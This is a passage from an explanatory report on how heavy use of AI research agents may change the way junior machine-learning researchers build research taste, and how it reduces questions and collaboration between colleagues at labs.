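Nobody seems to have similarly measured machine-learning researchers. A lab could ask researchers to find mistakes planted in a set of experiments, then repeat the test with new experiments after several months of heavy agent use. It would need a comparison group that used agents less, which may be hard to find at a frontier lab.

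### How do junior researchers acquire taste?

Research taste is skill at judging which problems matter, which results to believe and which approaches are dead ends. Labs still need people who have it. *rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' research judgement, cites a METR assessment of four frontier labs that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Senior researchers developed their taste during years when they also ran experiments by hand, and it isn't clear how their successors will develop it.

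*How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (Raffel, 2026) describes how quickly the old apprenticeship is disappearing. A Gemini model wrote, debugged and launched a set of experiments in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The same work would have taken Raffel or one of his students a day or two. A successful junior researcher once told him that they had succeeded by getting very good at running experiments quickly, which is a much smaller advantage now that anyone can ask an agent to do it.

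One argument is that taste comes from failing at things yourself. *Earning taste and judgment* (2026), an essay about software careers, describes taste as a by-product of thousands of repetitions, and says junior people will have to seek taste out deliberately now that agents will do those repetitions. In the data experiment, a student who cleans the papers herself might catch her script deleting the equations and learn that a bad score doesn't always mean a bad idea, which she would miss if she saw only the agent's final score.

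The Trio trial gives this argument some support, since the people who ran into more errors learned more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) also gives it some support. In randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. None of these trials measured taste, though, and learning a library is a much smaller task than learning which problems to work on.

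The opposing argument is that taste comes from seeing the results of many ideas, and getting those results used to be slow. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), machine-learning researcher Chris Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Suppose half of a student's favourite ideas would work. If she tests six in a year, the share that succeeds has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so she can't tell poor judgement from bad luck. With 50 tests, the standard error falls to 7 points.

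*Free the PhD* similarly suggests that doctoral students could reach the frontier of a field in weeks instead of years, then spend most of their time choosing problems and designing studies. Direct evidence for this is scarce. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers would probably never have discovered this by hand, but nobody tested whether their later predictions improved.

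Olah's essay also supports the case for hands-on work. He warns researchers against trying to pick the perfect problem before "getting their hands dirty" and suggests helping with somebody else's project first. Agents can now do much of the work a helper would do, so a busy colleague has less reason to give it to a beginner.

Fast feedback is probably most useful to people who can already tell why an experiment failed. A beginner who can't will learn the wrong lesson from a faulty experiment, and with agents she can do so 50 times a year instead of six. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* argues that students now have to evaluate AI's work before they have fully learned the judgement this requires. In an account published by Boston University, a public-health student on an internship couldn't properly review the software AI had written for a data pipeline.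 The student's manager and colleagues also had little background in that kind of programming, so they spot-checked the output instead of reading the code.

Supervisors may also find it harder to see who is learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, an observational study that followed 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) argues that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them gains skill, depending on whether AI replaces their practice or adds to it. A student who hands in ten finished experiments may have understood all of them or none. To find out, a supervisor could ask for a written prediction before each run. *rTaste* tests agents in a similar way, by comparing the results they expect from their proposed experiments with the actual results.

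### Fewer questions between colleagues

Junior researchers have also learned by asking colleagues, and this is changing too. One Anthropic employee reported asking far more questions than before, but directing 80–90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them less often, but acknowledged that the junior colleagues got better answers and learned faster. Some staff were glad not to take up colleagues' time, and others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their teams hadn't changed.

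OpenAI's records and observations of behaviour show that researchers posted less in a main technical-support channel during 2026, fewer attended office hours, and one team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI counts only top-level posts in that channel, so the decline doesn't show whether the remaining conversations became longer or harder, though they may well have. One person at Anthropic said they depended on their team 80% less, but that the last 20% was crucial.

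The team that ended its office hours may hear less about which parts of its systems need improving. If several researchers ask about the same setting, the team has a reason to fix it, but it may never learn that the setting is confusing if agents work around it. The team could recover some of this information by searching the agents' logs.

Asking colleagues for help also built working relationships. One employee quoted by Anthropic in June 2026 said that work had run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which helping someone get a script running created a little debt and some awareness of each other. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee saw each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Researchers who don't ask colleagues can also miss useful information. In the data experiment, a colleague who helped with the script might have mentioned that the team no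 longer trusted one of the benchmarks.

Another employee said that on good days they felt nothing they did mattered, because everything was automated. On days when everything broke and they didn't understand why, they realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people's views, but the second employee's account fits what Balepur and colleagues found in students.

ezyang (2026), an engineer who blogs about coding agents, recommends treating the agent as a very fast typist and spending at least some time reading every edit as it appears. This is practical with one agent, but much less so for a researcher who has four running at once.
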